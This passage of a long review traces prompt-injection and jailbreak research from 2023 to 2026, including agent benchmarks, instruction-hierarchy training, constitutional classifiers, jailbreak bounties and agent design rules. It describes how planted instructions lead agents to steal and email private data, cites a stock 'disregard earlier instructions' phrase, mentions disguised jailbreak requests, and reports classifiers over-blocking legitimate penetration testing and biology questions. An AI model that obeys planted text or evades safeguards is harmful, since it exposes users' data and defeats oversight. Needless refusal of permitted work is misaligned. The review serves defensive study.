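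Few applications could do much for an attacker. When Rehberger checked ChatGPT's store, it had 445 approved plugins, and only 51 used the standard method for getting access to a user's account on another service. Willison, an enthusiastic user, wrote in June that he had not kept using any third-party plugin. He used ChatGPT's own browsing and code tools every day, but OpenAI ran those separately from plugins. Other products often had nothing to attack. Google rated an image leak in one of its developer tools as high impact but low likelihood, and Embrace the Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* agreed, because the tool could not yet load remote content. If a chatbot had no tools, an attack had to persuade the user to give something away, and some of the attempts in the Bing Chat tests were too blatant to fool many people.

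The attacks were also unreliable. Rehberger's YouTube transcript failed on Google's chatbot, Bard, because Bard could not load it and made things up. ChatGPT sometimes stopped to ask for confirmation. Nobody knew how often such failures happened, because the demonstrations tested single cases. Iqbal, who evaluated ChatGPT's plugins, called the existing evidence of attacks through them anecdotal. Jailbreak researchers could report success rates for hundreds of requests, which made their results easier to compare and probably easier to take seriously.

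There was little sign of criminal use. Rehberger described the examples before his email attack as "mostly amusing and harmless". A writer at *Second Thoughts*, a technology blog, had seen successful demonstrations against many AI services but no reports of an actual crime. The lack of reports is weak evidence, since victims would seldom have noticed a hidden line of text. Still, Rehberger's email attack worked only on someone who had connected a mailbox to ChatGPT and then used another plugin to open the attacker's page, and probably few people did that in 2023.

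## 2023 to 2024: what better instruction-following did to each attack

In 2023 researchers began to measure how often planted instructions work, and several found that the most capable models followed them most often. One explanation is that companies had trained their models to follow instructions better. This training would help a model keep to its developer's rules when a user tries to override them, but it would also make the model more likely to follow instructions planted by a stranger. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, and most of it concerns planted instructions, not jailbreaks.

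### The argument in steps

1. A developer writes rules into the system prompt. A model that follows instructions poorly may drop them when a user pushes back, so training it to obey the developer more reliably should make it keep them.
2. This training mostly rewards the model for doing what an instruction asks. It does little to teach the model to check who wrote the instruction.
3. A planted instruction reaches the model in the same context as everything else. The model may take it as one more instruction, and its training then makes it more likely to comply.
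4. A more capable model is also better at carrying out whatever it has started to do.

*Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) takes its main lesson from a pattern in its tests, where models that did better at their assigned task also followed injected instructions more often.

Obeying the developer more reliably often doesn't help a model resist jailbreaks. Companies train many safety rules into the model itself, and Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that a jailbreak often doesn't conflict with any earlier instruction. Better instruction-following can even help the attacker, through the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described. For both attacks, it therefore matters whose instructions the model has learned to follow.

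### Obeying a command and completing it

The third and fourth steps describe different effects, but an attack success rate combines them. A planted instruction succeeds only if the model obeys it and then manages to do what it asks:

P(success) = P(obeys the planted instruction) × P(completes it once obeyed)

Suppose a weak model follows 60% of planted instructions but completes only 30% of those it follows, so the attack succeeds 18% of the time (0.6 × 0.3). A strong model follows only 50% but completes 90% of those, so the attack succeeds 45% of the time (0.5 × 0.9). Anyone who saw only that attacks succeed 2.5 times as often against the strong model would probably conclude, wrongly, that it was more likely to follow planted instructions.

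The two effects also need different fixes. If stronger models are more willing to follow strangers' instructions, better training might fix that. If they are only better at finishing tasks, attackers benefit from the same skill that users pay for, so no developer will want to remove it.

### Do stronger models obey more readily?

Some of the earliest evidence came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks, one of which tested prompt injection with 1,000 examples. The prompt tells the model to repeat or capitalise some sentences and not to follow any instructions in them. It then gives a few worked examples, followed by a sentence that is itself a command. The correct response is to repeat or capitalise the command without obeying it.

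The contest scored this task by loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct continuation. A perfect model has a loss of zero. The models were trained with about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ arithmetic operations. The smallest had a high loss because they couldn't reliably copy a sentence. Loss fell until about 10²¹ operations and then rose in every series of models. Among the large models, the highest losses came from two series that OpenAI and Anthropic had trained further on human ratings of their output.

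The argument predicts this. The score also depends on how the reply begins, so it measures whether a model obeys more than whether it can complete the task. But loss can rise sharply while the attack success rate barely changes. If p, the probability of the correct answer, falls from 5% to 0.5%, the loss rises from 3.0 to 5.3 (using natural logarithms), although the model would almost always have been wrong in either case. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that growing confidence in wrong answers could produce such a rise.

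The trend might also not continue. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that on six of the 11 prize tasks, performance recovered once the models were large enough. Performance on the injection task had already reversed once, from improving to getting worse, so it was hard to predict how still larger models would do.

*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) describes a broader test called BIPIA. The researchers gave 25 models emails, news articles, tables and programming questions that contained planted instructions, and asked each model to summarise the material or answer a question about it. The 86,250 test prompts used 125 planted instructions, placed at the beginning, middle or end of the material. Some instructions would only distract the model, while others had a specific harmful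 aim, such as getting the user to install fake antivirus software.

The average attack success rate was 11.8%. GPT-4 had the highest rate, 31.0%, followed by GPT-3.5 at 26.2%. Attacks tended to succeed more often on more capable models, with a correlation of 0.64 across all 25 models. Capability was measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. A straight-line relationship with capability accounts for about 41% of the variation in success rates between models. WizardLM-70B had the third-highest capability rating, but attacks on it succeeded only 8.0% of the time.

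The correlation disappeared on programming tasks. GPT-4 recognised some of the harmful code and refused to pass it on, especially when the code would have changed the user's files. Yi and colleagues add that Chatbot Arena measures general ability and may not reflect coding skill well.

BIPIA can't separate the two factors in the formula, because it scores only the finished reply. A failed attack might mean that the model ignored the instruction or that it attempted the task and did it badly.

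Following instructions well can also protect a model. In a further experiment, Yi and colleagues added a reminder not to obey commands in the material, together with either worked examples or a layout that put the material in an earlier turn of the conversation. On programming tasks, both versions cut GPT-4's attack success rate from 28.6% to 1% or less, while GPT-3.5's fell from 28.4% to between 5% and 8%. The reminder is itself an instruction, which the stronger model seems to have followed better. The benefit was much smaller on questions about tables, where the material was longer, and even the better version cut GPT-4's rate only from 34.7% to about 30%.

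### Agents that can act on the instruction

Two benchmarks from 2024 tested agents with tools, which may need to take several actions to carry out a planted instruction. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker goals to make 1,054 cases, and ran them on 30 agents. Each case starts after the agent has fetched the text the user asked about, which contains the planted instruction. The benchmark checks what the agent does next.

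About half the cases require only one harmful action, such as unlocking the user's front door. In the others, the agent has to fetch private data and then email it to the attacker. These thefts provide measured values for something close to the two factors in the formula. The table compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when the researchers explained the tools to them in a written prompt.

| Model and outputs counted | Fetches the data | Sends the data once fetched | Completes the theft |
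|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, usable outputs | 37.6% | 77.4% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4, usable outputs | 32.7% | 97.7% | 31.9% |
| GPT-3.5, all outputs | 27.4% | 75.8% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4, all outputs | 32.4% | 97.7% | 31.6% |

Among usable outputs, GPT-4 began the theft less often than GPT-3.5 but completed it slightly more often overall, a milder version of the pattern in the invented example. When all outputs are counted, GPT-4 also began the theft more often, because nearly a quarter of GPT-3.5's outputs were unusable, for instance for breaking the required format. Counting only usable outputs gives a better measure of a model's willingness to obey, but the risk of using the model is better judged from all outputs. Comparing thefts begun with thefts completed separates willingness from skill only approximately, since fetching the data already takes some skill and an agent may still refuse to send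 it.

Which model complied more often depended partly on how the attack was worded. GPT-4 complied less often than GPT-3.5 with attacks that needed one action, 14.7% of the time against 18.8%, and the two models were level at about 24% across both kinds of attack. But when Zhan and colleagues added a stock phrase telling the agent to disregard its earlier instructions, GPT-4's rate rose to 47.0% and GPT-3.5's to 39.8%. Claude 2's rate fell from 11.4% to 3.4%, perhaps because the phrase made the attack easier to detect.

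The way the agent received its tools mattered even more. Attacks on the same version of GPT-4 succeeded 23.6% of the time when it worked from the written prompt, but only 6.6% of the time when it used OpenAI's built-in tool interface. A difference in capability can't explain this gap. The interface may have helped GPT-4 recognise which text came from a tool, though Zhan and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

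*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on whole tasks in four simulated settings: an office with email and a calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It pairs 97 user tasks with attacker goals to make 629 security cases. Ordinary software checks the result, for example whether money has left an account, because the planted text might also fool a language model used as the judge.

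The table shows how many user tasks each of ten models solved without an attack, and how often the same general-purpose attack reached its goal on each model.

| Model | User tasks solved without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.4% | 28.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 53.1% | 26.7% |
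| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.6% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.1% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 8.4% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 1.0% |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.73. Debenedetti and colleagues did not find this very surprising, because weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even after they obey the planted instruction. Even GPT-4o sometimes failed this way. When the goal was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker, it often did one but never both.

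Ability explains only part of how often the attack succeeds. Claude 3 Opus solved almost as many user tasks as GPT-4o, but the attack succeeded against it less than a quarter as often. Most of that gap probably comes from how readily each model obeys instructions.

The ranking of the ten models may also depend on how the planted instruction was phrased. Debenedetti and colleagues compared phrasings only on GPT-4o, where three other phrasings each succeeded less than 6% of the time.

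### Telling the two effects apart

AgentDojo could provide a better estimate of each factor. As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains, researchers can give an agent the attacker's goals as ordinary user requests. The share it completes estimates the second factor, how often the agent succeeds at the attacker's task once it obeys. Dividing the attack success rate by that share gives a rough estimate of how often the agent obeys.

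The SEP test (for "instruction-data separation"), which *ASIDE* (2025) uses, distinguishes the effects more directly. It puts the same short, unrelated instruction either among the model's instructions or in the data it has to process. If the model carries out the instruction when it is among its instructions, it is able to follow it. If it also does so when the instruction is in the data, it has obeyed text that it should have treated only as data. The test covers 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs, but it compares replies, so it can't show how an agent would handle an attack that takes several actions.

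Together, the benchmarks give good evidence that stronger models are better at completing a planted instruction, but weaker evidence that they obey one more readily. The evidence for the second claim comes mainly from the Inverse Scaling task and BIPIA's correlation for text, while InjecAgent's comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 gives mixed results.

*CyberSecEval 2* (2024) found the opposite. In tests that included both direct and indirect injections, larger models generally resisted better, although the injections succeeded against every model at least 17.1% of the time on average. The researchers suggest that better reasoning helped the larger models follow the system prompt and distinguish the user's instructions from third-party text. If so, the first step of the argument is right, but the third doesn't always follow.

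Later results are also uneven. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested models that rank search results and found that larger ones were usually more vulnerable. But one attack succeeded 99.9% of the time against the smallest Qwen3 model, more often than against any larger one. In a large attack competition in 2025, there was little correlation between capability and robustness, and *INFUSE* (2026) found that newer or more capable models were not consistently more robust.

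### Training models to rank instructions

If models are vulnerable because they obey whoever gives an instruction, training could teach them to be more selective. In April 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy that ranks the developer's system prompt highest, then the user's messages, then text from tools and web pages. A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction if it fits with the higher-ranking ones, and otherwise ignore it or refuse.

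The model has to learn both parts of this rule, because a model that ignored every user of the lowest rank would be safe but useless. Wallace and colleagues therefore built two kinds of training example.

For instructions that fit together, the researchers started with a compound request, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish". They used a language model to split the request into pieces, then put the pieces at different ranks. They trained a model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system prompt, which teaches it to keep following legitimate instructions from lower ranks.

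They trained the model to respond to conflicting instructions as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. To make examples of indirect injection, they took existing web-browsing examples and used a second model to insert instructions into the search results. They had trained this attacker by rewarding it for confusing the original model. The correct answer in each example was the one the original model would have given without the inserted text.

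Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version trained similarly but without the hierarchy. Resistance improved on all the main tests, with the largest gain, 63%, on attempts to extract the system prompt. To see whether the model had learned a general rule, the researchers had left some attacks out of the training data, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than web browsing. Resistance to these also improved, by up to 34%, and by more than 30% for jailbreaks. Performance on standard tests of ability stayed about the same.

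So the same training made both attacks harder. A model can get better at following its developer's instructions without becoming more likely to follow other people's, if it is trained to tell them apart. The trade-off in the original argument arises when a model follows instructions regardless of who wrote them.

The jailbreak result needs some caution, though. According to the paper, Wallace and colleagues put the jailbreak prompts in the system message, which has the highest rank, so strictly following the hierarchy would not have led the model to reject them. The improvement may instead have come from a broader tendency to refuse text that looks like an attack. Consistent with this, the model became more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. It also refused more harmless questions about its system prompt.

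The test of injections through tools was also fairly easy. The planted instructions were new to the model, but the attacker model that generated them had also generated training examples. A human attacker who studied the new defences might have done better, and Wallace and colleagues expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

### Where the hierarchy falls short

In *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*, Willison reported on a test of one of the first models with the hierarchy. Johann Rehberger, who had demonstrated the attacks on ChatGPT's plugins, concluded in July 2024 that system instructions were "still not a security boundary". He advised developers not to rely on them to protect data or control sensitive tools.

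Putting untrusted text at the lowest rank doesn't reliably help either. Gros and Gleave (2026) presented such text to seven models as if it were the result of a tool call. This did not broadly improve robustness, although they had expected it to act as a kind of quarantine.

Wallace and colleagues simplified the hierarchy for tool results, training the model to ignore every instruction it found in them. The rule itself fails when a user asks an assistant to carry out a document's instructions, a case Chang and colleagues described.

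Skill files are an extreme case. A skill is a package of instructions, often written by a third party, that a user installs to teach an agent a new kind of task. In *SKILL-INJECT*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) hid harmful instructions in skill files, and their attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time on leading models. The agent is supposed to follow the rest of the file, so it can't use the priority of the whole file to decide which lines to reject. It has to judge whether each action suits the task and whether the user or their organisation would allow it.

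OpenAI later reported that new training on the instruction hierarchy made a model better at following the safety rules in its system prompt, without making it less helpful, and better at resisting malicious instructions in tool results.

### More text to read and more tools to use

Planted instructions could have become a bigger problem even if models had never become better at following instructions. Once a chatbot reads web pages and email, the number of successful attacks depends on how many planted instructions it reads as well as on the success rate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assistant reads 10 planted instructions a year and 40% succeed, which makes four successful attacks. If a later assistant reads 1,000 a year and 4% succeed, there are 40 successful attacks, even though each attempt is one-tenth as likely to succeed.

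*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) takes this view of agents in general. Memory, tools and connections to other agents make an agent more capable than a chatbot, but each also gives attackers another way in.

The benchmarks can't show how much this growth mattered, because they plant instructions where the agent is expected to read them. But they do show that attack success depends on the agent's surroundings. In InjecAgent, success depended more on the user's request, which determined where the planted text appeared, than on the attacker's goal. Attacks worked better in free-form text, such as the body of a post, than in narrow fields, such as the name of a calendar event. In AgentDojo, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack setting, where the attacker controlled much of the text that the tools returned.

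Limiting the model's tools also greatly reduced the number of successful attacks. In one of AgentDojo's tests, GPT-4o chose the tools it needed for the user's task before reading any outside text, and could then use only those tools. The attack success rate fell to 7.5% without any retraining. The method can't stop every attack, because in 17% of the cases the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attacker's.

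Obedience and exposure are hard to separate, since companies gave models more tools partly because the models had become good enough to use them. Still, exposure probably explains more of the growing concern about planted instructions. The attack cannot happen without exposure, whereas the evidence that stronger models more readily follow instructions from strangers is mixed. Exposure also explains why concern about jailbreaks did not grow in the same way, because a jailbreak needs only a user and a chat window.

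## 2024 to 2025: jailbreaking the leading models takes longer

In 2023 a jailbreak prompt copied from a website could keep working on ChatGPT for months. By 2025 specialists needed hours to find a reliable jailbreak for the best-protected models, at least when they asked for help misusing biology, though they still found one for every system they tested.

Companies slowed attackers down by combining several defenses. They trained models to refuse more kinds of disguised requests and to reason about written safety rules. Around the main model they added safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that screen text. They also searched for new jailbreaks themselves so that they could fix them quickly.

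### Training a model to reason about its rules

Refusal training had mostly relied on example requests paired with the replies the company wanted, and the model had to infer the rules behind them. Adding more kinds of jailbreak to the examples makes a model refuse more of them, but an attacker can look for a kind that the examples left out, a weakness that Wei and colleagues had called mismatched generalisation.

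In December 2024 OpenAI introduced "deliberative alignment", which teaches a model the text of the rules. It applies to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes four steps.

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety examples.
2. It puts the relevant safety rules in the system prompt and collects answers whose working refers to those rules. A second model, which also has the rules, filters out poor examples.
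3. It removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on what is left, so that the model learns to recall the rules and apply them without having them in its context.
4. It trains the model further by trial and error, with rewards from a model that has the rules.

OpenAI illustrates the result with a request written in a simple code, from a user who wanted to take payments that the police couldn't trace. Its reasoning model o1 decoded the request in its chain of thought, recognized the attempt to trick it, checked the relevant policy and refused. In Wei and colleagues' tests, the ability to decode had helped only the attacker, but o1 could also use it to apply the rules.

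OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that o1 offered a better combination of refusing jailbreaks and answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. Both tests use fixed sets of prompts, so they don't measure how well o1 resists an attacker who keeps adapting.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that new training had made GPT-6 Astra significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also said it retests each model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds.

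### Building filters from written rules

The filters that Shen and colleagues tested in 2023 barely reduced jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic got much better results by training filters specifically to stop universal jailbreaks that would get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

They concentrated on universal jailbreaks because making such a weapon takes many steps, and a person without training can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A jailbreak that gets a detailed answer to 60% of questions is less useful than it sounds. If a process has ten steps and the chances of success are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real attackers would probably do better, because they can retry and combine jailbreaks.

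The method starts with a "constitution", a list of rules for what the filters should allow and block. For example, the rules on chemical weapons allow explaining high-school chemistry but forbid purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers then turn the rules into training data.

1. A model without safety training writes requests that cover every category on both lists, then writes answers to them. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
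2. Models translate and paraphrase these examples, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model that has descriptions of known jailbreaks generates new attacks.
4. The researchers add a large pool of ordinary, harmless text to reduce false alarms.

To cover a new danger, they can edit the rules and generate new data.

They then train two classifiers. The input classifier checks the user's prompt. It also blocks attempts to agree on a code that would make the reply unintelligible to anyone who had not read the prompt. The output classifier works while the main model is writing. After each token it estimates

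P(the complete reply is harmful | the tokens so far)

and stops the reply once the estimate passes a threshold. The user still sees replies as the model writes them, but may get only the harmless beginning of a forbidden one.

### Outsiders try to break the filters

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 active participants spent 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from an unprotected model. A language model graded the answers using a checklist for each question.

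None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. Under a stricter standard requiring full detail, no report answered more than five. Many of the better scores came from exploiting how answers were graded. Some participants reworded a question until it was almost harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to match the checklist.

Willison was disappointed that the target was a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The calculation above explains why Anthropic cared most about complete success, but an attacker who already has some expertise may need only one or two answers.

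The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, far too much for a real product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and a new set of rules about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that computer-generated jailbreaks succeeded against Claude 86% of the time without these classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could have been chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations, though the increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. Running Claude with the classifiers took 23.7% more computation.

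The participants in the first trial never attacked this version, so the thousands of hours of testing were done on a different system from the one with the low refusal rate.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to jailbreak a model into answering eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. The most successful methods included codes and harmless substitutes for dangerous words, so disguised text remained a weakness two years after Wei and colleagues described it.

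The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Entrants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could update them and investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them.

### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identified two gaps in the earlier design. The input classifier might miss a forbidden request that an attacker had scattered through a long, harmless text. The output classifier never received the request, so an attacker could also ask for a reply that made sense only alongside it.

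These disguises also made the model less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. Even a successful jailbreak may therefore produce bad advice, but the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the request. It more than halved the rate of serious jailbreaks but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they first had a small classifier screen everything and pass on only suspicious conversations. In the final system a "linear probe" does this first check. The probe computes a weighted sum of numbers that the main model has already produced while processing the text, so it adds almost no work. For the roughly 5.5% of traffic that it passes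 on, the system combines its score with that of a larger classifier:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares the designs. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got at least half the normal detail on more than five of eight questions.

| Design | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
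|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and reply | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic puts the final system's cost at about 1% of the cost of running the model.

The gain in protection is less certain than the savings. At the rate for separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious jailbreaks. If attempts were independent, the chance of finding one or none at that rate would be about 12%, so the final system's result could be partly luck.

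Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. But bounty hunters had also failed to find one for the version with two ordinary classifiers, and experts outside the programme found one using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

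### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak to the older system, because a publicly known method worked. The newer one took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to develop a new method. Both jailbreaks worked about equally well.

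The figure comes from a single pair of systems and covers only biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas, although the UK government summarised it as an improvement "between model generations". The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

The times also depend on who is attacking. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts, who may also have had help that an outside attacker would not get. For tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, internal policies and the reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off some protections so that they could examine others separately.

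Protection was much weaker for some requests and some models. Davies (2025) said in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Jailbreaking the latest models from different developers took from about 30 minutes to five hours. The institute also found that some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

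Davies attributes the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards, because more capable models were only slightly more robust in the institute's 2025 attack competition. This explanation fits the difference between topics, since a model's capability doesn't depend on which forbidden question someone asks.

By 2026 strong safeguards also covered areas beyond biology, but experts could still get past them in a working day. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times.

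### Forbidden topics and ordinary commands

Filters are suited to stopping jailbreaks partly because a company can list in advance what it wants to block. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous no matter who asks for them, and few people need them for legitimate work. The institute notes that topics with few harmless uses may be easier to defend without blocking useful requests. The attacker also needs the model to produce the forbidden information in some form, which gives the defender a second chance to catch it.

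An attacker may plant an instruction to do something the assistant properly does every day, such as forwarding the sales figures. Neither the instruction nor the email concerns a forbidden topic, and the email could be identical whether an employee or a stranger asked for it. To detect the attack, a filter would need information about what the user wanted, who wrote the instruction and who is allowed to receive the figures.

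Blocking every command in retrieved text would not be practical either. If an assistant read 10,000 emails, 3,000 of which asked somebody to do something, and only one of those requests was an attack, a filter that blocked them all would stop the attack but also block 2,999 harmless requests.

The contrast has exceptions, since some planted instructions ask for something obviously harmful and some forbidden topics overlap with legitimate work. After its model Claude Fable 5 was suspended in 2026, Anthropic published a list of the cybersecurity harms that the model's classifiers should and shouldn't prevent. SecurityBrief UK reports that the classifiers block ransomware, but also penetration testing, in which organisations hire people to attack their own systems.

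### Few topics and few developers

These gains covered only a few topics. In 2025 it was still easy to jailbreak a model into answering most forbidden requests, even if it had strong biology safeguards. Companies had sensibly started with the topics where a successful jailbreak could do the most damage.

Safeguards have since expanded to more topics. Anthropic gave Fable 5 cybersecurity classifiers that, when triggered, pass requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, whose safeguards cover biology and cybersecurity.

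Each added topic also brings more false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Before the update, people could trigger a switch by asking about symptoms or laboratory results. Anthropic had reported a very low refusal rate for its previous classifiers more than a year earlier.

The uneven protection across developers is harder to fix, because an attacker can choose the least protected model that is capable enough. The research organisation FAR.AI found that the cost of jailbreaking four leading models varied more than a hundredfold (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Models that anyone can download are even harder to protect, because users can cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off any filters, and the developer can't repair copies that people already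 have. According to Davies's talk, these models are 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed systems.

Strong safeguards on the leading models can still give society time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. The institute calls this period an "adaptation buffer". Its report cites estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If open models remain unprotected and the gap stays the same, the buffer for a new ability will last only about that long.

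## 2024 to 2026: assistants gain tools, and planted instructions can cause actions

While jailbreaks were taking experts longer, companies were giving their assistants more tools and access to data. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, could search an employee's mail and files. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025). Coding agents could run commands on a programmer's computer, and browser agents could act on websites where the user was already logged in. A planted instruction could now cause these products to take actions, whereas in most chatbots of 2023 it could only change the reply.

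The evidence ranges from staged tests to real attacks. In a demonstration, researchers play both attacker and victim. A patched vulnerability existed in a product people were using, though the company may have fixed it before any attacker found it. In an actual attack, someone tries the technique on people who haven't agreed to take part.

### Three abilities that together allow theft

In June 2025 Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave the dangerous combination a name. He warned that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has all of the following:

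- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside world

The email assistant that forwards the sales figures has all three, and the theft requires each one. The untrusted content carries the attacker's instruction to the model, the private data includes the figures to steal, and the way out lets them leave the company. A developer can check a design against this list without knowing how an attacker will word the planted instruction or how often the model will follow it.

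The ability to send data out is the easiest to overlook, because an agent can do it without a tool made for sending messages. Loading an image or offering the user a link can send private text to an attacker's server, as Rehberger's image leaks had shown in 2023.

Willison listed 14 products, including Slack, Google's NotebookLM and Claude's iPhone app, in which people had found this kind of flaw between April 2023 and February 2025. He had seen three more in the previous few weeks. The companies promptly patched almost all of these flaws, usually by blocking the route attackers could use to extract stolen data.

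That approach works when one company controls the whole product. It fails when users combine tools themselves, which became much easier with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect assistants to outside services. Each service might be safe alone, but a user who connects a mailbox, a web browser and a folder of private files may combine the three abilities without noticing. A single connector can also have all three. Willison describes an attack that researchers demonstrated on the official connector for GitHub, a website where programmers store code. The connector could read public bug reports that anyone can file, open private projects, and post their contents where outsiders could see them.

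### Meta's Rule of Two

Besides stealing data, an agent might delete files or make a payment for an attacker, and neither action requires a way to send data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) expanded Willison's list into a design rule that also covers these actions.

Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what it does. Meta presents the rule as a temporary measure until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

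Meta's own example is an email assistant under attack from a spam message. The table shows how removing each property would stop the theft.

| Property removed | Change to the assistant | Why the theft fails |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It processes mail only from trusted senders | The attacker's text never enters the context |
| Private data and sensitive systems | It runs in a test environment | There is nothing valuable to take |
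| Freedom to act or communicate | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | The data can't reach the attacker |

Each change makes the assistant less useful. If it ignores strangers, for example, it will miss the first message from a new customer. Ignoring strangers also doesn't stop the employee in Chang and colleagues' example, who plants an instruction in an internal email.

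Developers can recover some of the lost usefulness by changing which properties an agent has during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. But many products will rely on human approval, and Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. Some background tasks also fit the rule badly because nobody is there to approve them.

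The rule is meant to prevent only the most severe consequences, so an agent that satisfies it can still give a misleading answer. For example, the seller in Wang and colleagues' study needed only a recommendation from the assistant, not an action.

### EchoLeak

The best-known case from this period is EchoLeak, a patched vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that researchers at the startup Aim Security spent about three months working out how Copilot operated. They told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and published it on 11 June.

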